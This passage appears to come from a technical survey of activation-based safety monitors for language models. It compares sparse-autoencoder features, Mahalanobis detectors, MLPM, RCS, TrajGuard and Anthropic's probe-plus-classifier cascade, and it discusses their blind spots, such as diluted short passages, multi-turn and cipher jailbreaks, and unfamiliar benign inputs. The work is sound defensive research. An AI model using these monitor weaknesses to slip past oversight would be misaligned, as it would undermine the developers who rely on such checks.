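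Averaging is the simplest way to combine the activations of a text's tokens. With a linear score, averaging the activations and then scoring the result is equivalent to scoring each token and then averaging the scores. The order matters with a squared Mahalanobis distance, because the tokens' average squared distance equals the squared distance of their average activation plus a term for how widely the tokens spread. A text that covers many topics can therefore have a high average distance even if its average activation is ordinary.

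Activations averaged over tokens also vary less than single-token activations. If the builder fits the covariance to averages and the monitor scores single tokens, ordinary tokens will look abnormal. Short prompts can cause a milder version of the same problem when the fitting data consists of long prompts.

On long inputs, averaging can hide a short harmful passage. If 20 tokens in a 1,000-token document score 5 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.88, barely above the −1 of a fully benign document. The maximum would be 5, but using the maximum makes false alarms more likely as the text grows. If one benign token in 10,000 exceeds the threshold and tokens are independent, the chance of a false alarm is about 10% for a benign text of 1,000 tokens and about 63% for one of 10,000.

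Kramár and colleagues encountered both problems in their work on Gemini. Probes that used a learned weighted average triggered too often on long contexts, so they tried using the highest token score instead. They also tried computing a weighted average within each ten-token window and taking the maximum over windows. With windows, a short passage can still trigger the probe, but a single odd token has less influence.

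### Raw activations, principal components and learned projections

A raw activation keeps everything the layer computed and requires no extra processing. But it has thousands of correlated dimensions, which create the covariance problem described in the previous section. Projections ease that problem by discarding some directions, and they differ in how they choose which to discard.

Principal component analysis is especially likely to discard the directions that separate the classes when one direction has nearly all the variance, as in many language models. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. A few extremely large values, often at the first token, cause this, and earlier research found that they depend little on the input. In GPT-2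 the first component held 97% of the variance, so a builder who kept enough components to explain 95% would keep only that one, which would probably contain little information about harm.

Leaving out the first token reduced the top direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7%. Such a dominant direction can also distort Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage, or a ridge constant equal to the average variance. If one direction holds 99.7% of the total variance, the average is more than 300 times the typical variance in the other directions. Adding a constant that large would make the variances of the other directions nearly equal, so the monitor would do little more than compare plain means along them. The builder can avoid this by removing the dominant direction before computing the covariance.

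A learned projection, such as Hua and colleagues' network, is trained on class labels, so it can separate the known classes well in few dimensions. But training may discard directions that don't help separate the training examples, and a new kind of attack might differ from benign requests along exactly those directions.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually makes the vector longer. It is a small network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. The encoder computes how strongly each feature fires, and the decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results:

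z = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D z + b_D

Here x is the activation, z the list of feature strengths and x̂ the reconstruction. The matrices W and offsets b are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The SAE is trained to reconstruct x accurately. The version Chen and colleagues use also penalises the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. Their SAEs convert each activation from an 8-billion-parameter model, a list of 4,096 numbers, into 16,384 features, of which roughly 100 are active on a typical input.

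In a small example, activations have two numbers and an SAE has three features, with directions A = (0, 1), B = (0.87, −0.5) and C = (−0.87, −0.5). The encoder uses the same directions, with offsets of zero. For the activation (1, 2), the dot products are 2 for A, −0.13 for B and −1.87 for C. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so only A fires, with strength 2. The decoder returns 2 × (0, 1) = (0, 2).

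The reconstruction has lost the 1 in the first position. If safe and harmful activations differed in that position, a monitor that used only the features would miss some of the evidence. The loss can be large in practice. Delisle and Tan's SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but almost all of that variance lay along one direction. The SAE missed 33% of the variance in the other directions.

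A standard SAE also encodes each token separately, so a feature that fires on an injected instruction may be inactive a few hundred tokens later. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) gives each feature a memory, a state that is updated at every token to λ times its previous value plus (1 − λ) times the feature's strength at that token. Training sets λ separately for each feature. At λ = 0.99, a token's contribution halves after about 69 tokens. In the paper's case study, the features with the longest memories kept prompt injections detectable over long contexts.

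### Class statistics on sparse features

The simplest class statistic for a feature is its firing rate, the share of a class's examples on which it fires. If a feature fires on 2% of safe inputs and 30% of harmful ones, then firing adds log(0.30/0.02) = 2.71 to the log-likelihood ratio, and not firing adds log(0.70/0.98) = −0.34. Not firing is weak evidence of safety because the feature also doesn't fire on most harmful inputs.

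If the features fire independently within each class, the monitor can add up their contributions, which again gives a linear score. The score starts from a constant, the sum of every feature's contribution when silent, and the monitor adds a feature's weight if that feature fires. In this example the weight is 2.71 + 0.34 = 3.05. This is a linear probe on the on-off pattern, with weights computed from firing counts instead of learned by training.

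The independence assumption fails when features overlap. Suppose the SAE contains an exact duplicate of the feature above. The duplicate provides no new information, but the monitor adds 2.71 twice, so it multiplies the odds of harm by 225 instead of 15. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the estimated probability of harm rises to 18% instead of the correct 1.5%. Duplicates also distort the ranking, because evidence shared by several features counts more than evidence found in only one. A trained probe handles this better because it can split one weight between the two copies.

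Exact duplicates are an extreme case, but partial overlap is common. In each of the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, 38 to 106 features partly aligned with the dominant direction and together reconstructed it, so these features are unlikely to fire independently.

Small samples can also produce estimated rates of zero. If a feature fires on none of 20 harmful examples, a single firing in use would make the score minus infinity. A common fix adds one imaginary example where the feature fires and one where it does not, which makes the estimated rate 1/22, or 4.5%. The safe rate is usually easier to estimate because safe examples are plentiful, and discarding them to balance the classes can hurt performance. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty from 1 to 10 positive examples.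 Using all the negative examples instead of an equally small number raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty.

Firing rates don't measure how strongly a feature fires, which can matter. Chen and colleagues clustered similar inputs and listed the features that fired on more than half of the safe inputs in each cluster, then did the same for the unsafe inputs. The two lists had a median overlap of at least 94% on every model, so they concluded that safe and unsafe inputs differed in how strongly the features fired. However, their test can't detect features like the one above, because a feature that fires on 2% of safe inputs and 30% of unsafe ones appears on neither list. On LLaMA3-8B, about 330 of the 400 features they examined were on neither list.

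### Anomaly detection on masked features

Chen and colleagues use SAE features to detect unsafe responses without modelling the unsafe class. They tested six models, from Qwen2-1.5B to Gemma-4-26B, with about 206,000 safe examples for each. The method has four steps:

1. Train an SAE on the activations from the safe examples.
2. Group the resulting feature vectors into 50 to 200 clusters around their means.
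3. Build a mask that keeps only the features that fire most often on safe data, between 25 and 400 of the 16,384.
4. For a new input, find the nearest cluster mean and add up the absolute differences from it over the masked features. A large total raises the alarm.

A more elaborate version learns a separate mask for each cluster and, on most models, a small adjustment to the SAE. It scores an input by how badly the masked SAE reconstructs the input's activation. The unsafe test data consists of harmful requests, hateful language and jailbreak attacks. The table gives averages over the five larger models. The recall averages are calculated from the paper's figures for each model.

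| Method | Input | AUROC | Recall at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Raw activations | 0.893 | 48% |
| Gaussian mixture | Raw activations | 0.903 | 61% |
| Masked distance | SAE features | 0.904 | 47% |
| Learned masks | SAE features | 0.909 | 62% |
| Supervised linear probe | SAE features | 0.986 | 94% |

The masked distance beats plain Mahalanobis distance by 0.011 in AUROC, but the advantage disappears at a 5% false-positive rate. A Gaussian mixture on raw activations does about as well as the learned masks, so the SAE is not essential to the result. The supervised probe's advantage is much larger, with recall of 0.91 to 0.96 on these models, compared with 0.41 to 0.64 for Mahalanobis distance. On Qwen2-1.5B, no unsupervised method reached an AUROC of 0.80.

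The paper explains this by arguing that similar inputs share a small set of active features, so the detector faces far fewer dimensions than the SAE has. Consistent with this, 18 to 41 principal components of the most active features explained 90% of the variance within a typical cluster on the five models measured. But choosing the most frequent features separately for each cluster, which should suit this structure best, lowered the average AUROC from 0.904 to 0.790. The mask itself raised AUROC by 0.119 on GPT-oss-20B and 0.090 on Gemma-4-26B, but changed it by at most 0.014 on the other four models.

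The method's main weakness is unfamiliar benign data. When Chen and colleagues added two benign datasets that were new to the detector, the AUROC of the masked distance fell to between 0.27 and 0.75. The threshold that flagged 5% of familiar benign inputs flagged 12% to 92% of the unfamiliar ones.

Unsafe inputs and unfamiliar benign inputs fell into different clusters, so they fixed this by rescaling the score separately in each cluster. The rescaling used labelled samples of 1% of the unsafe data, 1% of the unfamiliar benign data and half of the familiar safe data. AUROC rose to at least 0.96 on every model. But 1% of the unsafe data is about 3,100 examples, over ten times the 250 that Ermellino and colleagues use to train a classifier for one domain. The unfamiliar benign test data also came from the same two datasets as the calibration sample, so the fixed detector was not tested on unfamiliar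 benign data from a third.

The title describes the method as unsupervised, which is accurate for the SAE, the clusters, the mask and the distance, since none of them uses an unsafe example. The calibration step is openly supervised, and labels are also used in two other places. The safe pool includes the benign parts of two labelled safety datasets and the model's correct refusals of jailbreak attacks, so someone had to separate safe from unsafe first. Chen and colleagues also selected settings such as the number of clusters by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples, and they describe no separate validation set for this. A builder with no unsafe data could not have known to choose 50 clusters for Ministral-8B, where AUROC was 0.914 with 50 clusters but 0.77 with either 25 or 100.

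### Are SAE features more accurate than raw activations?

The broadest comparison found no consistent benefit from SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested 113 classification datasets, mainly on Gemma-2-9B. The researchers selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the classes and trained a logistic regression on them. For each dataset, they then picked the method with the best validation score, once with the SAE probes among the candidates and once without. Including the SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC and gave no meaningful gain when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. For mislabelled examples, they compared SAE and non-SAE probes directly, and the SAE probe did no better.

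The choice of tokens can make SAEs look better than they are. When both methods used only the last token, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used each feature's maximum over the whole prompt but the baselines still used only the last token. When the baselines also used the whole prompt, the figure fell to 8.7%.

The supervised tests by Chen and colleagues are more favourable to SAE features. On the five larger models, a linear probe on SAE features averaged 94% recall at a 5% FPR, compared with 85% for a linear probe on raw activations. A small neural network on raw activations also reached 94%. This suggests that the SAE helped by adding a non-linear step, which a builder can do without an SAE. Most of these variants were run only once, so small differences between them mean little.

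These results can all be correct, since Kantamneni and colleagues used at most 128 features from general-purpose SAEs, while Chen and colleagues used all 16,384 from SAEs trained on their own data. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, similarly attributes earlier disagreements to differences in features, token choices, classifiers and the strength of baselines, rather than to any single factor.

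Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE features often held up worse than raw activations on new kinds of input, which weakens the case for using them. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English text but only 0.64 in French translations, because it did not fire on the French phrase at all. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that SAE features, like raw activations, can pick up shortcuts specific to a dataset. It also had to take its SAE features from layer 27, the deepest layer with a ready-made SAE for its model, while its raw-activation classifier used layer 31.

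### What readable features are worth

SAE features are attractive mainly because a person can inspect them. Unlike a monitor that uses a direction in raw activations, a monitor built on SAE features can list which features raised the score for a flagged request, with short descriptions that a language model has written from example texts.

Inspecting sparse features can reveal a flaw in the training data. Kantamneni and colleagues found that one feature separated human-written from AI-written text with an AUROC of 0.82, although it fired mainly on punctuation. The AI texts in the dataset were more likely to end with a full stop. The researchers also found this flaw with an ordinary probe by running it over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it scored highest, but that took more work.

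A similar analysis can show why a monitor fails. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) added irrelevant context or new formatting to requests and tracked the effect on safety classifiers built on SAE features. For each request and type of change, they picked 20 features that shifted consistently. Those features accounted for 43% of the total feature contributions to the score changes on one model and 56% on the other, so a builder can investigate them first.

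Feature descriptions can be wrong. One feature identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A feature labelled "deception" therefore needs to be checked before anyone treats its activation as evidence of deceit.

Retraining the SAE can also change its features. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing each one worsened the language model's predictions. In the five most affected models, an average of 43 to 48 of the top 50 had no close match in a second training run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Removing the dominant direction before training raised the share of top features that recurred to between 73% and 99.5%. Their ranking measures importance to the language model, so the features that matter most to a harm monitor may be more stable. A builder can check this by training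 the SAE twice.

Raw activations are the better default for the alarm, since SAE features have no reliable accuracy advantage and need an extra network. An SAE encoder with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 features performs about 67 million multiplications per token, compared with 4,096 for a linear probe. That is under 1% of the computation an 8-billion-parameter model does for each token. A builder who wants the explanations can run the SAE only on requests the monitor flags.

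## Harmful requests: class statistics compared with text classifiers

Developers usually screen requests for harm with a guard model, a text classifier made by fine-tuning a language model to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Examples include Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard. The versions tested below have 5 to 9 billion parameters, so a guard can be as large as the model it protects.

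Monitors that use class statistics detect harmful requests with far less computation than text classifiers. In published tests they also match or beat most guard models on accuracy, but many of these tests favour the new monitor for reasons that have little to do with activations.

### MLPM: class means at several layers

The monitor by Chrabąszcz and colleagues, called MLPM (Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator), checks a prompt before the model starts to answer. It reads the last prompt token's activation at several layers. For each layer it stores what it needs from the safe mean, the harmful mean and a shared covariance. From the squared Mahalanobis distances to the two means, D₀² (safe) and D₁² (harmful), it computes a probability of harm at layer l:

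p_l = exp(−½D₁²) / [exp(−½D₀²) + exp(−½D₁²)]

It then multiplies each layer's probability by a learned weight, adds up the results and applies the sigmoid function σ, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

P(harm) = σ(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_Lp_L)

Converting to probabilities first limits the influence of any one layer. A log-likelihood ratio of 5 gives a probability of 0.993, so raising it to 35 barely changes the probability.

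Training penalises large layer weights in a way that sets many of them to exactly zero, and the monitor skips the layers with zero weight. Using a subset of layers consistently worked better than using one layer or all of them. The useful layers were mostly in the middle of Mistral, Llama and Qwen3 but near the end of OLMo2, so a builder can't copy the choice of layers from one model to another.

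The table shows how much each part contributes on Llama-8B, as average F1 over eight datasets of prompts.

| Distance | Last layer only | Several layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 77.2 | 83.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 86.3 | 88.3 |

Most of the gain comes from the covariance. With the covariance included, adding layers raises F1 by 2 points on Llama-8B and 3.4 on Mistral-7B, but by less than 1 on the other two models. Like Llama-8B, the other three models need little labelled data. On these models, 1,000 labelled prompts gave an average F1 within about 2 to 3 points of the full training set's.

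### What the benchmark averages measure

On the same eight datasets, MLPM running on OLMo2-7B beats the best guard model, while MLPM running on Llama-8B falls just short of it. The last column of the table leaves out HarmBench and Simple Safety Tests, which contain no benign prompts, so no monitor can raise a false alarm on them. That column and the bottom row are calculated from the paper's figures.

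| Monitor | Average F1, all eight | Average F1, six with benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| MLPM on OLMo2-7B | 90.2 | 87.2 |
| WildGuard | 88.9 | 85.4 |
| MLPM on Llama-8B | 88.3 | 84.6 |
| MLPM on Mistral-7B | 87.6 | 83.6 |
| MLPM on Qwen3-8B | 86.0 | 81.8 |
| Granite Guardian | 85.6 | 84.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.6 | 73.0 |
| ShieldGemma | 73.1 | 70.7 |
| Flagging every prompt | 70.8 | 61.1 |

The bottom row shows that a program can get a fairly high average score without distinguishing harmful prompts from benign ones. Flagging every prompt would score 70.8, only 2.3 points below ShieldGemma. The effect is strongest on WildJailbreak, which has 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones. Flagging all of them gives an F1 of 95.0, slightly above MLPM's 94.7 on Llama-8B.

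Training data also affects the comparison. Chrabąszcz and colleagues fitted MLPM to WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train WildGuard, so the comparison between those two is fairly even. The other guard models learned from different data with different definitions of harm, and one of the eight tests is the WildGuardMix test set.

MLPM's score depends on its training data. When the researchers fitted MLPM on OLMo2-7B to two other datasets, its average F1 fell from 90.2 to 82.5 with Aegis and to 84.3 with ToxicChat. Both scores are below Granite Guardian's but above Llama Guard 3's. The drops of 6 to 8 points are several times the gap between MLPM and WildGuard.

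MLPM's false-alarm rate varies with the type of prompt and the model. On seven benign datasets, MLPM flagged an average of 0.7% to 1.1% of prompts on the four main models, compared with 1.3% for WildGuard and none for Granite Guardian or ShieldGemma. But these datasets consist largely of exam questions, mathematics and code, which look nothing like harmful requests. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the Llama-8B version flagged 3.9%. On a reasoning model, DeepSeek-Distill-Llama-8B, MLPM flagged 51% of the questions from the MMLU exam benchmark, so a builder needs to test each model separately.

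In a further experiment on WildGuardMix, where many prompts are harder to classify, the model refused every prompt that MLPM flagged. On Llama-8B, the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer fell from 36.2% to 15.5%, while refusals of benign prompts rose from 2.5% to 5.9%. On Mistral-7B, which refuses much less often by itself, harmful answers fell from 78.3% to 15.9% and benign refusals rose from 1.9% to 6.2%.

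The remaining errors were concentrated in subtle kinds of harm. All four versions of MLPM misclassified the same 24% of prompts about stereotypes and discrimination and 17% of those about fraud. No prompt about violence or cyberattacks was misclassified by all four.

### RCS: why the researchers added malicious examples

Hua and colleagues study models that accept images as well as text. Their method is Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS), but they began with a simpler detector that used only benign data. They fitted it to activations from the middle of the LLaVA model on 414 examples from MM-Vet v2, a benchmark of questions about images. The detector's Mahalanobis distance separated the rest of MM-Vet v2 from three collections of jailbreak attacks with an AUROC of 0.994, compared with 0.955 for the best earlier method, JailDAM.

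The test was easy because all the benign examples came from MM-Vet, the dataset used to fit the detector. The detector could score well by separating MM-Vet questions from everything else, without any information about harm. Even embeddings from FLAVA, a separate general-purpose model for images and text, gave an AUROC of 0.977. On a later test with many benign sources, the best classifier using FLAVA embeddings reached only 0.617.

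The test was also uneven for the text-and-image guard models. LLaVAGuard, for example, had an AUROC of 0.755, but its developers had not fitted it to MM-Vet.

Hua and colleagues then tested JailDAM, which also models only benign data, with some unfamiliar benign inputs, including questions about medical images. Its recall fell only from 97.6% to 94.5%, but its precision fell from 94.9% to 56.9% because it flagged unfamiliar inputs as attacks.

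RCS addresses this by also modelling malicious data. As described earlier, its score is the distance to the nearest benign Gaussian minus the distance to the nearest malicious one. The network that first compresses each activation is trained to gather each dataset into its own cluster and to push the benign and malicious averages apart.

Suppose a question about an X-ray is 12 units from the nearest benign Gaussian and 20 from the nearest malicious one. A benign-only detector with a threshold of 10 would flag it. With a threshold of zero, RCS would not flag it, because its score is 12 − 20 = −8.

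The main test had equal numbers of benign and malicious examples and included an attack type missing from the training data. The table gives averages over 20 runs for RCS at its best layer. HiddenDetect is the strongest earlier detector on LLaVA.

| Model and method | AUROC | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, RCS with Gaussians | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% |
| LLaVA, RCS with nearest neighbours | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% |
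| LLaVA, HiddenDetect | 0.901 | 79.9% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, RCS with Gaussians | 0.981 | 98.2% | 24.2% |

The ranking is excellent, but a monitor that blocked 15% to 24% of benign requests would be unusable. The researchers chose each threshold to maximise a mix of balanced accuracy and F1 on validation examples from the training sources. They suggest that a deployed system could use a stricter threshold to keep false alarms below 1%, and argue that recall would stay high because the AUROC is high. But a high AUROC doesn't guarantee high recall at a strict threshold, as Gao's AgentDojo test showed, and the researchers don't report recall at such a threshold.

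Malicious training examples only help detect attacks that resemble them. When RCS's training data contained no multi-turn attacks, which start with harmless questions and slowly become harmful, it failed on them. Adding just 5 to 10 examples greatly improved detection, but someone has to notice a new kind of attack before they can collect examples of it.

### TrajGuard: scoring the response as it appears

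MLPM and RCS classify a request before the model starts its response, whereas *TrajGuard* scores the response token by token. A jailbreak prompt can disguise a harmful request, but the model can't give useful instructions without stating their content in some form. In the paper's measurements, activations at the end of jailbreak prompts often overlapped with the benign class, then moved towards the malicious class as the response continued.

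The monitor works as follows:

1. In advance, it fits Gaussians to 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions at eight layers, after reducing each activation to 64 principal components. It uses no harmful responses for this, because many models refuse to produce them.
2. At each new token, it subtracts the distance to the malicious mean from the distance to the benign mean. It averages the result over the last eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, and then over the layers.
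3. It smooths this average, r_t, over time: p_t = 0.2r_t + 0.8p_{t−1}.
4. If p_t stays above the threshold for three tokens in a row, generation pauses and a language model judges the prompt and the partial response. If it answers "unsafe", the response ends. Otherwise, the monitor resets its score and generation continues.

The smoothing delays the alarm slightly. If r_t jumps to a new level, p_t covers about half the distance after three tokens and 90% after eleven. The three-token rule is a compromise between missed attacks and false positives. On the Vicuna-7B model, raising an alarm after a single token reduced successful attacks from 5% to 2%, but false positives increased by 8.9 percentage points instead of 1.5. Waiting for five tokens let 10% of attacks succeed.

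The next table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over 12 kinds of jailbreak. Qwen3Guard is Alibaba's guard model.

| Protected model | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard | *TrajGuard* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 20% | 7% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 21% | 8% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 26% | 9% | 10% |
| Vicuna-7B | 75% | 24% | 8% | 5% |

Llama Guard 3 had no effect on the success rate of attacks written in cipher, which stayed between 16% and 41% depending on the model. *TrajGuard* reduced the rate to between 10% and 19%. The model has to decode such a prompt to answer it, and its activations can then carry the decoded meaning.

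However, the guard models in this test read only the prompt, although Llama Guard can also classify responses. The competing system also read the response and had a language model check it. The test therefore doesn't show how much of that system's advantage comes from activations and how much from reading the response.

An experiment on Vicuna-7B comes closer to separating the two by removing the activation monitor and having the judge read the text every 40 tokens. The false positive rate was the same as the full system's, 1 percentage point above the unprotected model's, but the added delay rose from 190 to 750 milliseconds per response. The researchers don't report how many attacks this version stopped, so the experiment shows that activations save time but not that they catch more attacks.

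The activation monitor was not enough on its own either, since removing the judge raised the increase in false positives to 18.4 points. With both in place, the judge ran an average of 0.06 times per request on ordinary instructions and 0.47 times on XSTest, which includes safe questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

Scoring the response also means that the model writes part of it before the alarm. For most attacks, the system stopped the model after about 18 to 33 tokens, but attacks that place the request inside nested fictional stories took 86 on average. A service that streams text to users would have to hold back that many tokens or risk showing them the start of a harmful answer.

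### Comparing activations and text on equal terms

Other comparisons have similar problems. *Safety Beyond the Interface* reports that a small neural network on Llama-3.1-8B's activations reached an F1 of 83.5 on the AEGIS 2.0 dataset, against 81.9 for WildGuard. However, the guard models' scores come from earlier papers, not new runs. The paper also notes that BeaverTails, the second dataset in the comparison, tests for harmful responses instead of harmful prompts.

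Training both kinds of classifier on the same examples makes the comparison fairer. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) did this on 15 models in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. One of their monitors was Latent Guard, an existing class-statistics method that measures the angle between an activation and each class mean, then averages the difference between the angles over all layers. They tested it on requests reworded, framed persuasively or wrapped in jailbreaks.

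A simple word-counting classifier ranked harmful requests better than Latent Guard on every model when Latent Guard used activations from the last token of the user's instruction. Latent Guard ignores the covariance, and using it made a large difference in MLPM, so this result alone is weak evidence about the stronger methods. But the researchers also trained linear probes, which have the same form as a Gaussian monitor with a shared covariance, on activations from the same token. The probes only matched a text classifier that used general-purpose sentence embeddings, even though the monitored model had billions of parameters.

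The monitor worked better when it read the last token before the response, catching 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the model's own refusals at the same false-positive rate. However, much of this signal reflected whether the model was about to refuse. The model had actually refused some of the extra prompts the monitor caught, but the researchers' keyword search had missed those refusals. A monitor that detects an upcoming refusal adds little when the model refuses, and it can't catch a harmful request that the model has no tendency to refuse. RCS reads the prompt at the same token, so its high scores may partly reflect refusals too.

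Text classifiers have a related weakness, because they classify the request rather than what the model will do with it. In *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), the highest score by any guard model was 0.965 for recognising harmful inputs and 0.842 for predicting the protected model's behaviour.

ShieldGemma, the guard model that scored 0.965, came last among the guard models in the table above, possibly because its threshold for flagging prompts was high. In tests by Chrabąszcz and colleagues, it flagged none of the prompts in the benign datasets and only about 53% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench. Missing that many harmful prompts lowers F1 even if the model generally scores harmful prompts above benign ones. A lower threshold might have closed much of the gap to MLPM.

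### Cost, policy and access

Class statistics clearly need fewer computing resources than text classifiers. For a 15-token prompt on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, MLPM adds about 0.0002% to the computation of reading the prompt, even if it uses all 32 layers. Its stored numbers take up less than 1 MB, compared with about 16 GB for a typical guard model. RCS needs more computation because of its compression network, but adds only about 5.5% to the time of one pass through the model.

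A guard model has to process the whole text again. *Safety Beyond the Interface* cites delays of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for various guard models, while its own activation monitor took less than 1 millisecond. The paper adds the guard's time to the main model's, which assumes that they run one after the other. A service can avoid part of the delay by checking the prompt while the main model begins its answer, but it still has to run the extra computation.

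The policy is easiest to change in a text classifier that takes its rules as written instructions, because an operator can edit the instructions without new examples. Changing the policy of a classifier with fixed rules requires new training data. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes an approach between these two, in which a written "constitution" of allowed and forbidden content guides the generation of synthetic training data. An operator changes the policy by editing the constitution, then retrains the classifier.

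Refitting class statistics to relabelled examples takes only an ordinary processor, but a rule such as "allow this for verified security staff" is hard to express through examples. Synthetic examples generated from a constitution could also supply the labels for class statistics.

The main restriction on activation monitors is that they require access to the model's activations, so only the company that runs the model, or someone using an open-weight model, can build one. A customer who uses a closed model through an API can still screen requests with a text classifier.

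Developers also have to refit an activation monitor for each new model, and how well it works depends on that model. MLPM's average F1 rose from 84.8 on a 1-billion-parameter Llama to 90.5 on the 70-billion version. It was only 78.3 on Llama-8B before instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. A text classifier's accuracy on a given set of prompts is the same whichever model it protects.

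### Cascades

A cascade runs a monitor that needs little computation on all traffic, and a classifier that needs more only on the cases the monitor flags. The monitor's threshold has to be low because a harmful request it misses never reaches the classifier. The operator can set it low because a false alarm at this stage leads to some extra computation instead of a refusal.

The best-documented example is Constitutional Classifiers++, which Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic to block jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a linear probe with trained weights. A Gaussian monitor with a shared covariance could replace the probe, since it also computes a linear score.

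The probe reads Claude's activations while the model writes. If its score crosses a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, which reads the prompt and the response together. The final score combines both:

z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is −0.25, so a confident classifier can overrule a moderately suspicious probe.

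The system keeps the probe's score because the two stages make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards, the probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less in their scores than two text classifiers did. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. The researchers used the test data to choose the best weights, which could exaggerate the benefit, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

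The table compares four designs. It gives each design's compute use relative to the oldest, and the last column shows the number of serious vulnerabilities per million attempts to break the system.

| Design | Computing cost | Refused production traffic | Vulnerabilities per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
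| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The probe mainly reduces compute. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The complete system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the single classifier that reads both sides of the conversation. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, whereas the first published version of Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7%.

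Anthropic also cites a fall in refusals, from 0.38% in that first version to 0.05%. The probe is not the reason for the fall, since the table shows that the cascade of two text classifiers refused slightly less. When the researchers tested the probe alone, it also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

The evidence for better security is weak. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the earlier cascade's rate, they would have expected 1.7, so the difference could easily be chance. The designs also protected different Claude models, and the testers' target questions changed between rounds. The results do support the claim that the final system, which uses less compute, was not noticeably easier to break.

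A cascade could also make RCS more practical. RCS has a 15% false-positive rate on LLaVA, which is far too high for refusals, but as a first stage it would send about one benign request in seven to a text classifier. That would still save most of the compute needed to run the classifier on every request.

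## Linear probes trained on the same activations

The linear probe in Anthropic's cascade computes the same kind of score as a Gaussian monitor with a shared covariance, but its weights are learned through training. Some papers use the word "probe" for both kinds of monitor. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), for example, lists LDA and the plain mean difference as probing methods alongside logistic regression.

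### How training sets the weights

Suppose the builder has N labelled activations, where yᵢ is 1 if example i is harmful and 0 if it is safe. The probe's score is s = wᵀx + b, and the sigmoid function turns it into a probability of harm, p = σ(s). The usual objective, which *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) writes out for its own probe, is the logistic loss plus a penalty on large weights:

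L = −(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + α‖w‖²

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. An optimiser changes w and b in small steps that reduce L.

Examples on the wrong side of the boundary have the most influence on training. A harmful example that scores 3 has a predicted probability of 0.95 and a loss of 0.05. One that scores −3 has a loss of 3.05 and changes the weights about 20 times as much at each step.

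The penalty matters because activations have many dimensions. With 1,000 examples and 4,096 dimensions, some set of weights will almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. Doubling those weights doubles every score and lowers the loss, so without a penalty the weights would grow without limit. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, adding the penalty raised the average AUROC of logistic regression from 0.928 to 0.952.

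A stronger penalty has much the same effect as shrinking the covariance in LDA. If the classes are the same size, a very strong penalty makes the weights proportional to the difference between the class means, as a very large ridge constant does in LDA.

### A probe learns only the boundary

A linear probe on 4,096-dimensional activations learns 4,097 parameters. A Gaussian monitor with a shared covariance must estimate two means and about 8.4 million covariance entries, although its final score also needs only 4,097 parameters. The extra estimates describe the shape of each class, most of which doesn't affect where the boundary should go.

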